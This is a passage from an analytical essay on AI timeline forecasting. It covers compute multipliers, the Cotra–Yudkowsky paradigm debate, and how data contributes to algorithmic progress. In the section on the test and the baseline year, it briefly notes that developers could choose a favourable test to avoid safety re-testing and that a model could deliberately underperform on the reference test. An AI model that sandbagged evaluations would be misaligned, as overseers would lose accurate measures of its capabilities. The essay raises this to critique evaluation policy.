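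The growth rate therefore depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each larger than the last. Their multiplier relative to an LSTM grows by 63 per cent a year, because it rises with training compute, which grows about fourfold a year. The multiplier stays at two if the baseline is an ordinary transformer.

This undermines forecasts that treat physical compute and the multiplier as separate trends. If gains are scale-dependent, the multiplier's yearly growth h is partly a result of the growth g in physical compute. With g at 4.2 and h at 1.63, a requirement of one million times today's effective compute, in LSTM terms, would be met in 7.2 years. If a shortage of chips or power reduces g to 2, a forecaster who keeps h at 1.63 would predict 11.7 years. But slower growth in compute also reduces h, to about 1.27, so the wait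 becomes 14.9 years.

Forethought applies this to policy proposals that would limit the size of training runs, for example to 10^24 FLOP, and also restrict research on algorithms. The research restrictions are meant to stop the cap from weakening as methods improve threefold a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply the effective compute of a capped run by 59,000. With a doubling every 13 months, the multiple would be about 600. The 13-month figure is for 10^18 FLOP and would be different at the cap, but the direction of the argument holds: if most gains need more compute, the cap alone prevents more of them. Plans that let training runs grow but try to hold back better methods would be less effective for the same reason. Forethought suggests that if nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by so much that someone would notice.

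Forecasts of automated research depend partly on how fast methods would improve if compute stopped growing, which this evidence does not settle. The record at fixed compute suggests slower progress than the usual rates. But larger computers may make possible kinds of improvement that nobody could have found at smaller scales, in which case the past record is a poor guide.

### Whether mixture-of-experts gains grow too

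The factor of two for mixture of experts is the largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues treat as constant. They based it on comparisons in other papers and called it uncertain. In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, trained more than 300 models and measured how much compute a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, needs to match the loss of a mixture-of-experts model. The mixture-of-experts model's advantage grew with the compute budget as a power law, and it also grew as the model activated a smaller share of its experts, the sub-networks that divide the work.

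For a model that activates 3.1 per cent of its experts, their formula predicts an advantage of more than sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP. They tested this with a model of 17.5 billion parameters that uses 0.85 billion for each token. After training on a trillion tokens, it did slightly better than a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same data, and it used about a seventh of the compute. This confirms the size of the gain at one scale, but the claim that the gain keeps growing with scale depends on the smaller runs and the fitted formula.

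Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, also found in more than 280 experiments that the savings increase with scale. They report that earlier researchers, who kept the dataset fixed while enlarging the model, had concluded that the advantage disappears above a certain model size. Mixture-of-experts models do best with fewer active parameters and more data than dense models, so their advantage shrinks if the data can't grow. With a budget of 10^22 FLOP, for example, the formula of Ludziejewski and colleagues recommends 18.8 billion parameters and 89 billion tokens for a dense model, but 12.2 billion active parameters and 137 billion tokens for a model with 32 experts.

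A commenter in *on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, a LessWrong discussion of the Gundlach paper, thinks the estimates are low because many papers train one dense model as an afterthought and give it about as much data as the mixture-of-experts model, which hides part of the difference. Based on experiments that avoid this problem, the commenter puts the gain at threefold for a model that uses one expert in eight and sixfold for a model that uses one in 32. In theory, though, such gains need not grow with compute. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions in which adding experts mainly changes the constant, not the exponent. In the formula for m(C), this changes b but not q, so the multiplier stays the same as compute grows.

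Replacing the factor of two with seven would raise the latest total for 2023 from 3,360 to about 11,800, much closer to Ho's 22,000. Seven is probably too high for that year, since the designs that Tian and colleagues tested were mostly adopted later. For 2025 and after, a constant factor of two looks too low.

### The test and the baseline year

All these measurements use loss on text. Larsen objects that a developer can get a different multiplier from the same two models by choosing another test. Suppose a new model uses the same training FLOP as its predecessor, but the old method would have needed 1.5 times as much compute to match it on text prediction and four times as much on mathematics problems. Larsen quotes OpenAI's rule of repeating safety tests after a doubling of effective compute. The mathematics result would trigger new tests, but the text result wouldn't. The rule didn't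 specify a measure, so a developer could have complied using either result. Larsen expects the problem to get worse as developers build systems that are better at reasoning but worse at recalling facts.

An old baseline can greatly inflate the multiplier. Larsen imagines a company that measures everything against the methods of 2016. If the LSTM's score on the chosen test stops improving with scale, the compute it would need to match a transformer rises without limit. Switching to transformers could then count as a millionfold increase in effective compute even if the two models have similar abilities. In the formula, this corresponds to p approaching zero. Gundlach and colleagues treat the multiplier as undefined in such cases.

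Nobody has measured how the multiplier changes with compute on the tasks people want AI systems to do. Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably works better at larger scales, because training can only strengthen successes if the model sometimes succeeds. Small models also seem to stop improving sooner. But this kind of training comes after several other stages, each with its own choices, and its main benefit may be on tasks unlike those in training, where there is no agreed way to measure it. At least one common technique, filtering out poor training data, may work worse at larger scales. Forethought cites a study in which it helped small runs but harmed sufficiently large ones.

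Under Larsen's alternative, companies would repeat their thorough safety tests after every gain of, say, 5 per cent on a simple benchmark. Companies can game benchmarks, but he points out that they could game effective compute the same way, since a model that deliberately does badly on the reference test appears not to have improved. A reader asked why not use plain FLOP, and he answered that after a large improvement in methods, two models with equal FLOP could differ greatly in ability. He also conceded that neither measure predicts which abilities will appear at 10^26 or 10^28 FLOP.

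His proposal suits safety policies better than forecasts, because a company can run a benchmark on a model it has already trained, but a forecaster can't run one on a model that won't exist for ten years. Benchmark points also have no price or supply for the forecaster to project.

### What a forecaster has to specify

The reply to all this is that a multiplier between two named methods, at a stated scale and on a stated test, is an ordinary experimental result that others can check. Over short distances, scale dependence also does little harm. Even with the exponents for the LSTM and the transformer, doubling the compute changes the multiplier by only a factor of 1.3, so a company that compares each model with the one before can mostly ignore it. The errors build up in forecasts that extend over many orders of magnitude. To make such a forecast checkable, its author has to state:

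- the baseline method, including how it divides compute between parameters and data, and how carefully anyone tuned it;
- the amount of compute at which the multiplier applies, and whether the old method or the new one uses that amount;
- the test, the score on it, and whether the models had any post-training;
- how fast physical compute was growing in the period behind the growth rate, and whether the forecast assumes the same growth;
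- whether the gains from separate innovations come from measuring them together or from multiplying individual results.

The comparison of Grok 4 with Cotra's lifetime anchor shows how much the baseline can matter. The comparison assumed that algorithmic efficiency had tripled every year since 2020, a 243-fold gain, which put Grok 4 at twelve times the anchor's median. But Cotra's baseline is the methods of 2020, which already included the transformer, while the threefold rate comes from models going back to 2012 and so includes the gain from replacing the LSTM. Since 2020, developers have gained nearly tenfold from dividing compute better between model size and training data, by the first version's estimate for training runs of 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and between two- and sevenfold from mixture of experts. Multiplied together, these gains come to 20- to 70-fold, which puts Grok 4 at between one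 and 3.5 times the median. This estimate leaves out better data and post-training, and the two gains it includes may be larger at Grok 4's scale. Nobody has measured those two gains together, so multiplying them may not give the right total.

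## Whether breakthroughs fit a smooth trend

All the multipliers measured so far compare methods that already exist. A forecast to 2040 or 2050 also depends on methods that nobody has invented yet, and using a fixed growth rate means assuming that future discoveries will raise efficiency about as much as past ones did. Yudkowsky rejects that assumption. He thinks the date of advanced AI depends on new ways of building it, which no efficiency trend captures.

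### The argument from new paradigms

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky treats AI researchers as economic agents who look for the cheapest and earliest route to the next milestone. Cotra's neural-network anchors describe one route, training a brain-sized model with trillions of updates, and she assumes that algorithmic progress makes it cheaper each year. Yudkowsky expects developers to take another route that uses computation differently and may have no equivalent of her parameter count.

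His evidence is that this has happened often before. When Moravec wrote in 1988, a chess program searched through possible moves and needed almost no training. By 2007, researchers were learning from large datasets but had no standard way to turn much more compute into better results. The winning entry that year in a Netflix contest to predict film ratings combined 107 models. One much larger neural network would not have done better, because making networks wider helped little and researchers could not yet train very deep ones.

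Yudkowsky also asks what Cotra's rate would have implied in the past. By his reckoning, if the compute needed halves every two to three years, then:

- a developer with pre-transformer methods could have matched GPT-2 using about twice its compute;
- a developer with the methods of 2006 could have played professional-level Go using 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo;
- methods from before deep learning could have reproduced any result of 2021 with about 50 times the compute.

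He finds these implausible, and later evidence supports him on GPT-2. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation gives the transformer a 77-fold advantage over the LSTM at 2017 compute levels, so doubling the compute would probably have been far too little. A forecaster can still multiply compute by 77, so this result counts against Cotra's rate but not against the idea of a multiplier. Go is a harder case for that idea. A program could in principle play perfectly by searching every continuation, but no computer could ever finish the search, so the multiplier exists only in theory.

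If existing methods would eventually produce transformative AI, a new paradigm can only bring the date forward. If they would never work, transformative AI has to wait for a new paradigm, and Cotra's dates may be too early. Yudkowsky's dialogue includes this objection, and he concedes that it is partly fair. He then separates the claim that the biological estimate is almost uninformative about the date from the claim that, according to his own model, Cotra's dates are too late.

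### Cotra's allowance for breakthroughs

In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Cotra had already distinguished steady progress from "breakthrough" progress, which makes a previously impossible or astronomically expensive task feasible. She used Hernandez and Brown's paper as her main source only for steady progress.

Karnofsky quotes more of Cotra's reasoning in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). She meant each anchor to represent both the route she described and a broad range of unknown routes of similar difficulty. Her argument that the anchors set an upper bound also covers paradigms unrelated to modern machine learning, and on its own would make her probabilities too low. She thought other distortions pushed them up, so she treated the results as a rough central estimate. Some of her technical advisers remained fairly confident that the probabilities were too low.

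Yudkowsky is wrong if he means that Cotra ignored new paradigms. But her treatment makes it hard to see how much of the probability for a given year, such as 2050, depends on a discovery, or to change only that part.

Karnofsky thinks a dramatically new approach is a distinct possibility but does not confidently expect one to dominate by 2040. When he wrote, deep learning had been the main source of AI breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and neural networks had been a leading contender for much longer. He suspects paradigms changed more often in the past because the field was making less progress. If he is right, a failure of scaling would make a new paradigm more likely, and that is also when a compute forecast would most depend on one.

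### The size of a jump

A sudden gain of J in the multiplier is equivalent to

log(J) / log(h) years

of ordinary progress in methods, where h is the multiplier's usual yearly growth. The forecast date moves by less, because physical compute is growing too. If it grows by a factor g each year, the date comes forward by log(J) / log(g × h) years. With g and h both at 3:

| Gain | Progress in methods | Change in the forecast date |
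|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 2 months | 1 month |
| 2× | 8 months | 4 months |
| 10× | 2.1 years | 1.0 years |
| 1,000× | 6.3 years | 3.1 years |

A tenfold breakthrough would therefore shift the forecast date less than many of the errors discussed so far. A thousandfold breakthrough would matter a great deal to a forecast for the next decade, but much less to one that already spans 2040 to 2080.

The three smaller sizes in the table come from Amodei. In a 2025 passage that Byrnes quotes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he writes that every leading company regularly discovers compute multipliers, frequently of about 1.2-fold, sometimes of about twofold and once in a while of about tenfold. He guesses that the total is about fourfold a year. He does not say how many of each size there are, but an invented mix shows how they could combine. Suppose that in four years a company finds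 one tenfold gain, three twofold gains and six of 1.2-fold:

10 × 2³ × 1.2⁶ ≈ 239, or 3.9-fold a year

The one tenfold gain supplies 42 per cent of the progress on a logarithmic scale. Without it, growth falls to 2.2-fold a year.

Such a mix looks smooth only over long periods. If discoveries arrive independently and at random at these average rates, the standard deviation of one year's progress is a factor of 3.7, almost as large as the average. Over ten years, the average yearly growth would typically be between 2.6-fold and 6-fold. If a company reached the same average entirely through 1.2-fold gains, the yearly standard deviation would be only a factor of 1.6. A steady past trend is therefore good evidence about the next decade if it came from many small gains, but much weaker evidence if it came from two or three large ones.

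### What is known about the actual gains

Nobody has published a representative list of gains and their sizes. The best-measured gains are mostly small, such as the 1.2- to 1.9-fold gains from components that Gundlach's team tested. Byrnes adds that the tokeniser of the recent model nanochat compresses text by only 0 to 15 per cent more than GPT-2's, depending on the text. He credits mixture of experts with a two- or threefold gain, and a commenter on his article credits Muon, a newer rule for updating parameters, with about twofold. The large gains came from the transformer and, at sufficient scale, from the 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between parameters and data.

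This list is missing a lot. Byrnes could not find a figure for the methods that let models handle long documents, although he thinks they are probably very important. He also names more than a dozen techniques that Gundlach's team did not test, all from models by DeepSeek and its Chinese competitor Moonshot AI. Companies also have good reason to keep their largest gains secret.

Byrnes doubts that tenfold gains are as common as Amodei implies. If Amodei's "once in a while" means three times ever, those gains alone multiply to a thousandfold. Byrnes takes Amodei to imply at least a 3,000-fold improvement over seven years, which he finds hard to believe without double counting. Some readers replied that Amodei gave fourfold only as the current rate. The separate gains may also overlap, as they did in Gundlach's experiments.

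The NanoGPT speedrun is a small public example of many successive gains. Since May 2024, contestants have competed to train a small version of GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. According to an analysis that another commenter posted, early progress followed one power law and later progress a shallower one. Each doubling of the number of records cut training time by about 43 per cent at first and by about 31 per cent later. The change came around the twelfth record, when contestants adopted a faster way of computing attention, the operation by which a transformer relates tokens to one another. Progress was regular when measured by the number of records but very uneven over calendar time. Some of the progress came from using the hardware better, which doesn't belong in the multiplier.

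### Gains that a multiplier can and cannot express

A large discovery need not be a problem for effective compute. If a new method needs a hundredth of the compute to match the old one at every scale, the forecaster raises the multiplier a hundredfold. The trend then has a step in it, but effective compute is still a usable measure.

A gain that appears only at scale is harder to recognise. Researchers may test a method on small models, find little benefit and discard it, though it would have saved most of the compute in a large run. The date of discovery may then depend on physical compute. Byrnes explains that the 2022 correction came when it did because the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and finding it required many expensive runs. He also quotes a 2018 claim by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, that 20 good graduate students from 1990 could plausibly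 have come close to the results of 2017 in three years, given later hardware, software tools and data, and a large budget. If Christiano is right, a compute trend captures many breakthroughs indirectly, because researchers find them once the hardware makes them useful.

Effective compute fails when the old method could not reach the new result with any amount of compute. Suppose that an old method's score on some test is

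score = 60 × (1 − C^(−0.2))

with C in arbitrary units. The score approaches 60 but never gets there. The old method needs 7,776 units to score 50 and about 780 million to score 59. If a new method scores 50 with 1,000 units, 59 with 2,000 and 61 with 3,000, its multiplier is 7.8 at a score of 50 and about 390,000 at 59. At 61 it is undefined, because no value of C gives the old method that score.

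The multiplier grew between 50 and 59 because the old method was close to its limit, not because the new method suddenly became much stronger. The halving time for ImageNet fell to 0.7 months at the highest accuracy for much the same reason. A forecaster who extended a trend through the multipliers at 50 and 59 would mistake the old method's failure for progress.

### Chatbots, images and reasoning

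Byrnes puts several of the most important changes in a separate category because he does not think they can really be measured as efficiency. They include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly and helped turn language models into chatbots. He also lists reasoning at length before answering, handling images or sound, and using tools.

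A commenter objected that the gains from RLHF and reasoning training can be measured in the usual way, by finding how much compute a larger model without this training needs to match the benchmark score of a small model with it. This is correct for any score that both kinds of model can reach. On an instruction-following benchmark, for example, RLHF has an ordinary, finite compute multiplier. It gives almost no gain on text prediction, which the commenter said only pre-training improves.

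A model that accepts only text cannot take in a photograph, and training it on more text will not change that. On a test that consists of photographs, the compute multiplier for adding image input is therefore undefined, unless someone first describes each picture in words. Likewise, a model without a search tool cannot report this morning's news, however much compute was used to train it. Developers can add such abilities at moderate cost, so they need not push back the forecast date. But past growth rates don't include them, so a forecaster has to decide separately whether the capability being forecast requires them.

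Reasoning models are the best test so far, because they were a clear change of method and researchers have tried to measure the gain. Epoch AI estimates that the early ones improved results on GPQA Diamond and MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, by about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have. At threefold growth a year, that is 2.1 years of progress in methods. This would make reasoning a large breakthrough, but of a size that Amodei's description includes. Part of the gain, however, came from extra inference compute.

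The efficiency gain from reasoning training depends on the test used to measure it. The commenter who wanted to count reasoning as efficiency also argued that it made advanced mathematics and independent programming possible, and that both were far out of reach for GPT-3 and GPT-4. If GPT-4's methods would have levelled off on such tasks, the multiplier for those tasks is undefined. There may be no gain when performance is measured by loss. Forethought suggests that reasoning training works better in larger models, in which case the gain also depends on scale. Amodei also seems to distinguish reasoning training from other efficiency gains. According to the commenter, he discusses it under the heading "shifting the paradigm", separately from the gains that shift the curve.

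### The record to late 2026

Scott Alexander judged on Astral Codex Ten in early 2026 that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky predicted had occurred. He finds only two kinks in AI trends. The size of training runs began to grow faster around 2010, which Cotra's forecast already took into account. Time horizons began to grow faster around 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models. Alexander considers this second change interesting but too small to overturn the method, and probably too small to matter in a forecast that spans twelve orders of magnitude.

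That judgement is fair for a one-off gain but less convincing if growth has become permanently faster. If the multiplier's growth rose from threefold to sixfold a year, the extra progress would amount to tenfold after 3.3 years and a thousandfold after ten, more than almost any single discovery would bring. Time horizons are not measured in units of compute, so they do not directly show the size of the change in effective compute.

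Cotra also got the slope wrong. By the figures Alexander uses, methods improved threefold a year instead of the 1.3-fold she expected. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of 65, nearly as much as two tenfold breakthroughs. Yudkowsky had warned that people looking back from 2040 would find some trend that events had followed, but that nobody could say in advance which trend it would be. Progress since 2020 does look smooth, as Cotra assumed, but she could not identify the rate beforehand.

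Yudkowsky gave mixture of experts as an example of a technique that might disrupt Cotra's calculation if it worked well enough, though he did not expect it to. Developers have since adopted it widely, and estimates of the efficiency gain range from twofold to sevenfold. At a halving time of two years, a sevenfold gain equals 5.6 years of the progress Cotra assumed. At the faster rates in later studies, it equals less than two years. Forecasters have treated it as part of the trend.

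Alexander gives Yudkowsky credit for a different argument, that advanced AI would arrive sooner than Cotra expected, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because researchers would invent something else in the meantime. Alexander thinks deep learning is succeeding quickly. But the kind of advanced AI they were forecasting had not arrived when he wrote, so he is judging the direction of current forecasts.

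Six years is also a short test. If a paradigm shift has a 5 per cent chance each year, there is a 74 per cent chance of seeing none in six years. Even if the yearly chance is 20 per cent, there is a 26 per cent chance of seeing none. The record is evidence against frequent shifts, but it provides little evidence about whether shifts are rare or never happen.

Byrnes still expects a breakthrough. He believes that a future type of AI will not get its abilities from training data, as language models do, and will need very little compute to reach human level once someone implements it efficiently. If so, developers may already own enough hardware, and the arrival of advanced AI will depend on when someone makes the discovery, which a compute forecast could not predict. Byrnes gives no date, so the smooth progress of language models neither confirms nor refutes his view.

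How well a compute forecast holds also depends on how much novelty advanced AI needs. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), another essay by Alexander, lists the main discoveries behind current models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, RLHF in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. He compares them to branches of an evolutionary tree. A system that differs from today's models only as much as reasoning models differ from earlier chatbots would still use pre-training, so most of the forecast would still apply. Very little of the forecast would apply to a system that branched off before 2010.

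### Adding a jump to the forecast

A forecaster can include breakthroughs by giving them a size and a yearly probability. This fits a commenter's suggestion that people extend the model in Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) with whatever they think is missing. It also addresses a criticism by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, quoted in Astral Codex Ten. Hobbhahn thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for variables such as the rate of algorithmic progress instead of distributions that change over time.

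In the earlier example, the requirement is one million times today's effective compute, and physical compute and the multiplier each triple every year. The trend alone meets the requirement in 6.3 years. A second version adds a 5 per cent chance each year of a thousandfold breakthrough. A final version also includes a 30 per cent chance that current methods can never meet the requirement, in which case meeting it depends on the breakthrough.

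| Assumption | Reached within 3.2 years | Within 6.3 years | Within 13.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend only | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Possible thousandfold breakthrough | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with a 30% chance that it is necessary | 15% | 78% | 85% |

The median is 6.3 years in every version, but the possible breakthrough adds a substantial chance of an early date, and the possibility that it is necessary adds a long delay in some cases. A forecaster who reports only the median would hide both effects. For a more distant requirement of 10^15 times today's effective compute, the possible breakthrough also shortens the median, from 15.7 years to 13.5.

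A forecast that adds a jump for breakthroughs should not count gains that are already in the trend. The growth rates forecasters use come from periods that included the transformer and other large discoveries. If methods improved threefold a year for ten years and one discovery accounted for a tenfold gain, the remaining progress averaged 2.4-fold a year. If that discovery accounted for a thousandfold gain, the remaining progress averaged 1.5-fold a year. A forecaster who models such gains separately has to start from the lower rate or reserve the jump for discoveries larger than any in the record.

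Forecasters also need to check whether any limit they set on progress in methods allows for a breakthrough. Cotra capped the improvement for her lifetime anchor at a hundredfold from the 2020 level, so that part of her model could not include a thousandfold breakthrough unless the forecaster raised the cap.

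## Data as a separate driver

Part of the multiplier's growth comes from larger and better collections of training data. Data has its own costs and limits, so a forecaster who extends the multiplier's past growth rate also assumes that data will keep improving as it has.

### Why compute cannot replace data

The loss equation that Ho and colleagues adapted in 2024 comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla:

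L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

As before, N stands for parameters, D for training tokens and E for the irreducible loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the fitted values A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. A developer can spend extra compute on a larger model or on more text, but a larger model shrinks only the term containing N.

Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens and cannot get more. With 6 × 10^24 FLOP, training a model of 100 billion parameters on all of them is close to optimal. Any further compute has to go into more parameters. The table compares the resulting reducible loss with the reducible loss the same compute would achieve if text were unlimited and the developer used the best ratio of parameters to tokens.

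| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters, with text capped | Removable loss, text capped | Removable loss, text unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^24 | 10^11 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| 6 × 10^25 | 10^12 | 0.128 | 0.118 |
| 6 × 10^26 | 10^13 | 0.110 | 0.083 |
| 6 × 10^27 | 10^14 | 0.101 | 0.058 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.094 | 0 |

With the cap, a thousandfold increase in compute is worth only a 27-fold increase with enough text. Even unlimited compute leaves a removable loss of 0.094. A developer with 85 trillion tokens could reach that loss with about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, 44 times the starting amount. Other caps give a similar limit. If a forecast requires a million times today's effective compute, extra compute on a fixed body of text can supply a factor of roughly 50, and new data or better methods have to supply the rest.

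Developers can also train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that the returns diminish after about four passes, as cited in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026). If four passes were as good as four times as much new text, the limit in the example would fall from 0.094 to 0.064.

The exact figures are not very reliable. A model with 10^14 parameters and only 10^13 tokens is far outside the range the equation was fitted to, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the equation's predictions get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted models and the predicted model widens. The equation also counts tokens regardless of content, so a page of spam adds as much to D as a page of a textbook.

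### How much of the multiplier is data

In 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that forecasters should track compute, algorithms and data separately, because much of what they call algorithmic progress comes from better data. He notes that Qwen3, a Chinese model, performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2, although the two have almost the same architecture and training setup. Millidge attributes the difference almost entirely to training sets that are larger and much closer to the tasks in benchmarks. He adds that Llama 2 would probably do better on questions nobody tests, such as those about obscure forum posts from 2008.

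More tokens also mean more training FLOP, so some of the difference between these models is ordinary compute. Millidge says he is arguing from experience and has no detailed evidence, but Ho finds the case persuasive in Epoch AI's review. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, theirs should differ by a factor of a million, which seems too much for the differences in their design to explain. Ho still isn't sure the case works quantitatively, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data also find very fast progress.

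Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data, with compute fixed, to see which change matters more. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web, with much more sophisticated filtering.

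The experimenters trained combinations of these with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. At 10^19 FLOP, the change in data from 2019 to 2025 was worth 12.0 times as much compute, and the change in model recipes 3.7 times. If the gains multiplied, the total would be

12.0 × 3.7 ≈ 44-fold

But when the experimenters measured both changes together, they found growth of 1.57-fold a year, and over six years that comes to

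1.57^6 ≈ 15-fold

Measurement error may account for some of the gap. The joint rate ranges from 11- to 20-fold within one standard deviation, and the experimenters think their true uncertainty about the model recipes is larger than their error bars. They also describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores. But gains that add up in benchmark points multiply in compute only if the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

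Taken at face value, the figures also don't settle how much of the progress came from data, because the answer depends on which change is made first. Adopting the 2025 data first gives a 12-fold gain, and the 2025 recipe then adds only another 1.25-fold. If the recipe changes first, it gives a 3.7-fold gain, and the new data then adds a factor of four. On a logarithmic scale, data's share of the 15-fold total is 92 per cent in the first case and 52 per cent in the second. A single multiplier describes the combined change correctly, but a forecaster who projects data and algorithms separately and multiplies the results (12 × 3.7, or about 44-fold) would overstate these six years of progress threefold.

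The choice of test also affects the result. The Pile, a large collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because that material helps little with questions in ordinary English. The combined rate of 1.57-fold a year is well below Epoch AI's threefold. The experimenters note that their runs were too small to show gains that appear only at scale. They think new model designs mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

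Gundlach and colleagues' experiments can't show how much data contributed, because they measured loss and did not vary the data. In the discussion of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that better training data only slightly improves the prediction of a fixed body of text, though it can do much more for benchmark scores. If so, Ho's 22,000-fold gain excludes most of the gain from data. The first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper left only about a factor of three of that gain unexplained, but this would then not be an upper limit on data's contribution.

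### Large models need less cleaning

The twelvefold gain from data comes from training runs about 50 million times smaller than the estimate for Grok 4. A small model has little capacity, so the choice of training data matters a great deal. Mohri and colleagues tested whether this is still true for larger models. They applied five standard filters to a sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The strictest filter kept 2.1 per cent of the text. They then trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text many times.

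A 15-million-parameter model trained on raw text seemed unlikely ever to catch up with most of the models trained on filtered text, but at 330 million parameters or more, the models trained on raw text did better than those trained with any of the five filters, given enough training. Some of the larger models even improved when the researchers added documents with shuffled words. Their explanation is that a large model can learn from good text without bad text interfering, while a filter removes some useful information along with the bad text.

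One prediction is that, for the 240 trillion tokens in one version of Common Crawl, training on raw text will beat training on text passed through a common filter at about 10^30 FLOP. That is 2,000 times the largest current estimates of the compute used in a training run, and would be reached in about five and a half years if compute grows fourfold a year. The prediction extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, and the experiments did not include mixture-of-experts models, synthetic data or post-training. Until runs reach that size, filtering should still help. *TBDFiltering* (2026), for instance, reports a significant improvement on eight tasks for models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens.

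The compute multiplier from data filtering appears to shrink as compute grows, whereas the transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases. A forecaster who measures both at 10^19 FLOP and applies the results to a 10^27 FLOP training run would overestimate the gain from filtering and underestimate the gain from the transformer. The gains from other ways of improving data may not shrink like this, because those methods add information that the web does not contain.

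### Distilled, synthetic and commissioned data

Distillation saves compute because the smaller model learns what a good answer looks like from a larger model's answers rather than from raw text. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters, and because the usual count leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, the saving appears as a compute multiplier of 30 or more.

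Distillation alone doesn't usually extend the frontier, because if the teacher fails at a task, its answers contain no solution for the student to learn. But better teachers produce better students. In an example from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 40-billion-parameter model distilled from a newer Claude model gets the same benchmark scores as a 100-billion-parameter model distilled from an older one. Byrnes thinks distillation from better teachers explains most of the roughly threefold yearly fall in the cost of running a model of fixed quality. If so, the cost will keep falling only while somebody trains stronger teachers by other means.

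Distillation can add capability when the teacher has an advantage over the student. For example, a developer can let a model think about a problem for a long time, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next model to reach them with less thought. The teacher is the model with extra time to think, which can do more than the same model answering quickly.

Synthetic data is training material written by a model. It includes worked solutions and new versions of existing text, such as those the developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 used. Models trained on other models' output risk model collapse, in which they repeat those models' errors, lose less common information and write in poorer language. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) cites two studies that have observed this in practice.

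People disagree about whether to count such gains as data or as algorithms. A commenter on Byrnes's article would count synthetic data as algorithmic, since better algorithms produce it. The Go program AlphaGo Zero, for example, generated all its own games, and its success is not usually credited to data collection. MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat* quotes a podcast speaker who also counts better web filtering as algorithmic, because researchers can study it with some GPUs and no human experts. For a forecast, it is more useful to classify data by what limits its supply. More compute and research can improve a filter, but they don't produce a banker's knowledge of how to build a financial model.

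AI companies buy that kind of knowledge. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. It adds that Scale AI, a data-labelling company, has moved from crowdsourced work towards qualified specialists. Other firms build reinforcement-learning environments, simulated settings where a model attempts a task and is scored automatically. The startup Mechanize builds them from real software systems. Epoch AI puts the data-related spending of OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions of dollars. Training FLOP doesn't include any of this work, so a forecast based on effective compute counts the resulting improvement as a better method.

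Private data may also explain some differences between laboratories. Another commenter on Byrnes's article observes that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matches two families of models from 2023 on a test of everyday reasoning with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes suggests that books are the reason, since Gopher's training set included 2.1 terabytes of them, about 20 times as much as the other models had. He accepts that better tuning could also explain the result. If books were the reason, other developers could not get the same gain from any published algorithm.

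### A guess about nanochat

Byrnes uses the 600-fold fall in training cost between GPT-2 and nanochat to check his view of where progress came from. He guesses that the saving, which took seven years, might divide as follows:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (optimisation for the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

The factor of eight reflects the change in training data from web pages linked on Reddit, used for GPT-2, to carefully selected educational text, used for nanochat. Byrnes says he did not check the split in detail. He chose the factors to be consistent with the total, so their agreement with it is not evidence for any one of them.

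Only the algorithms and the data belong in a compute multiplier. Together they account for a 40-fold gain, or about 1.7-fold a year, which is close to the 1.57-fold found in the later experiment between a GPT-2 recipe and a 2025 one. Data's share of the gain is larger in the experiment than in Byrnes's account, but in both it is larger than the algorithms' share. Both comparisons involve models of roughly GPT-2's ability, which benefit the most from clean data.

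### When public text runs out

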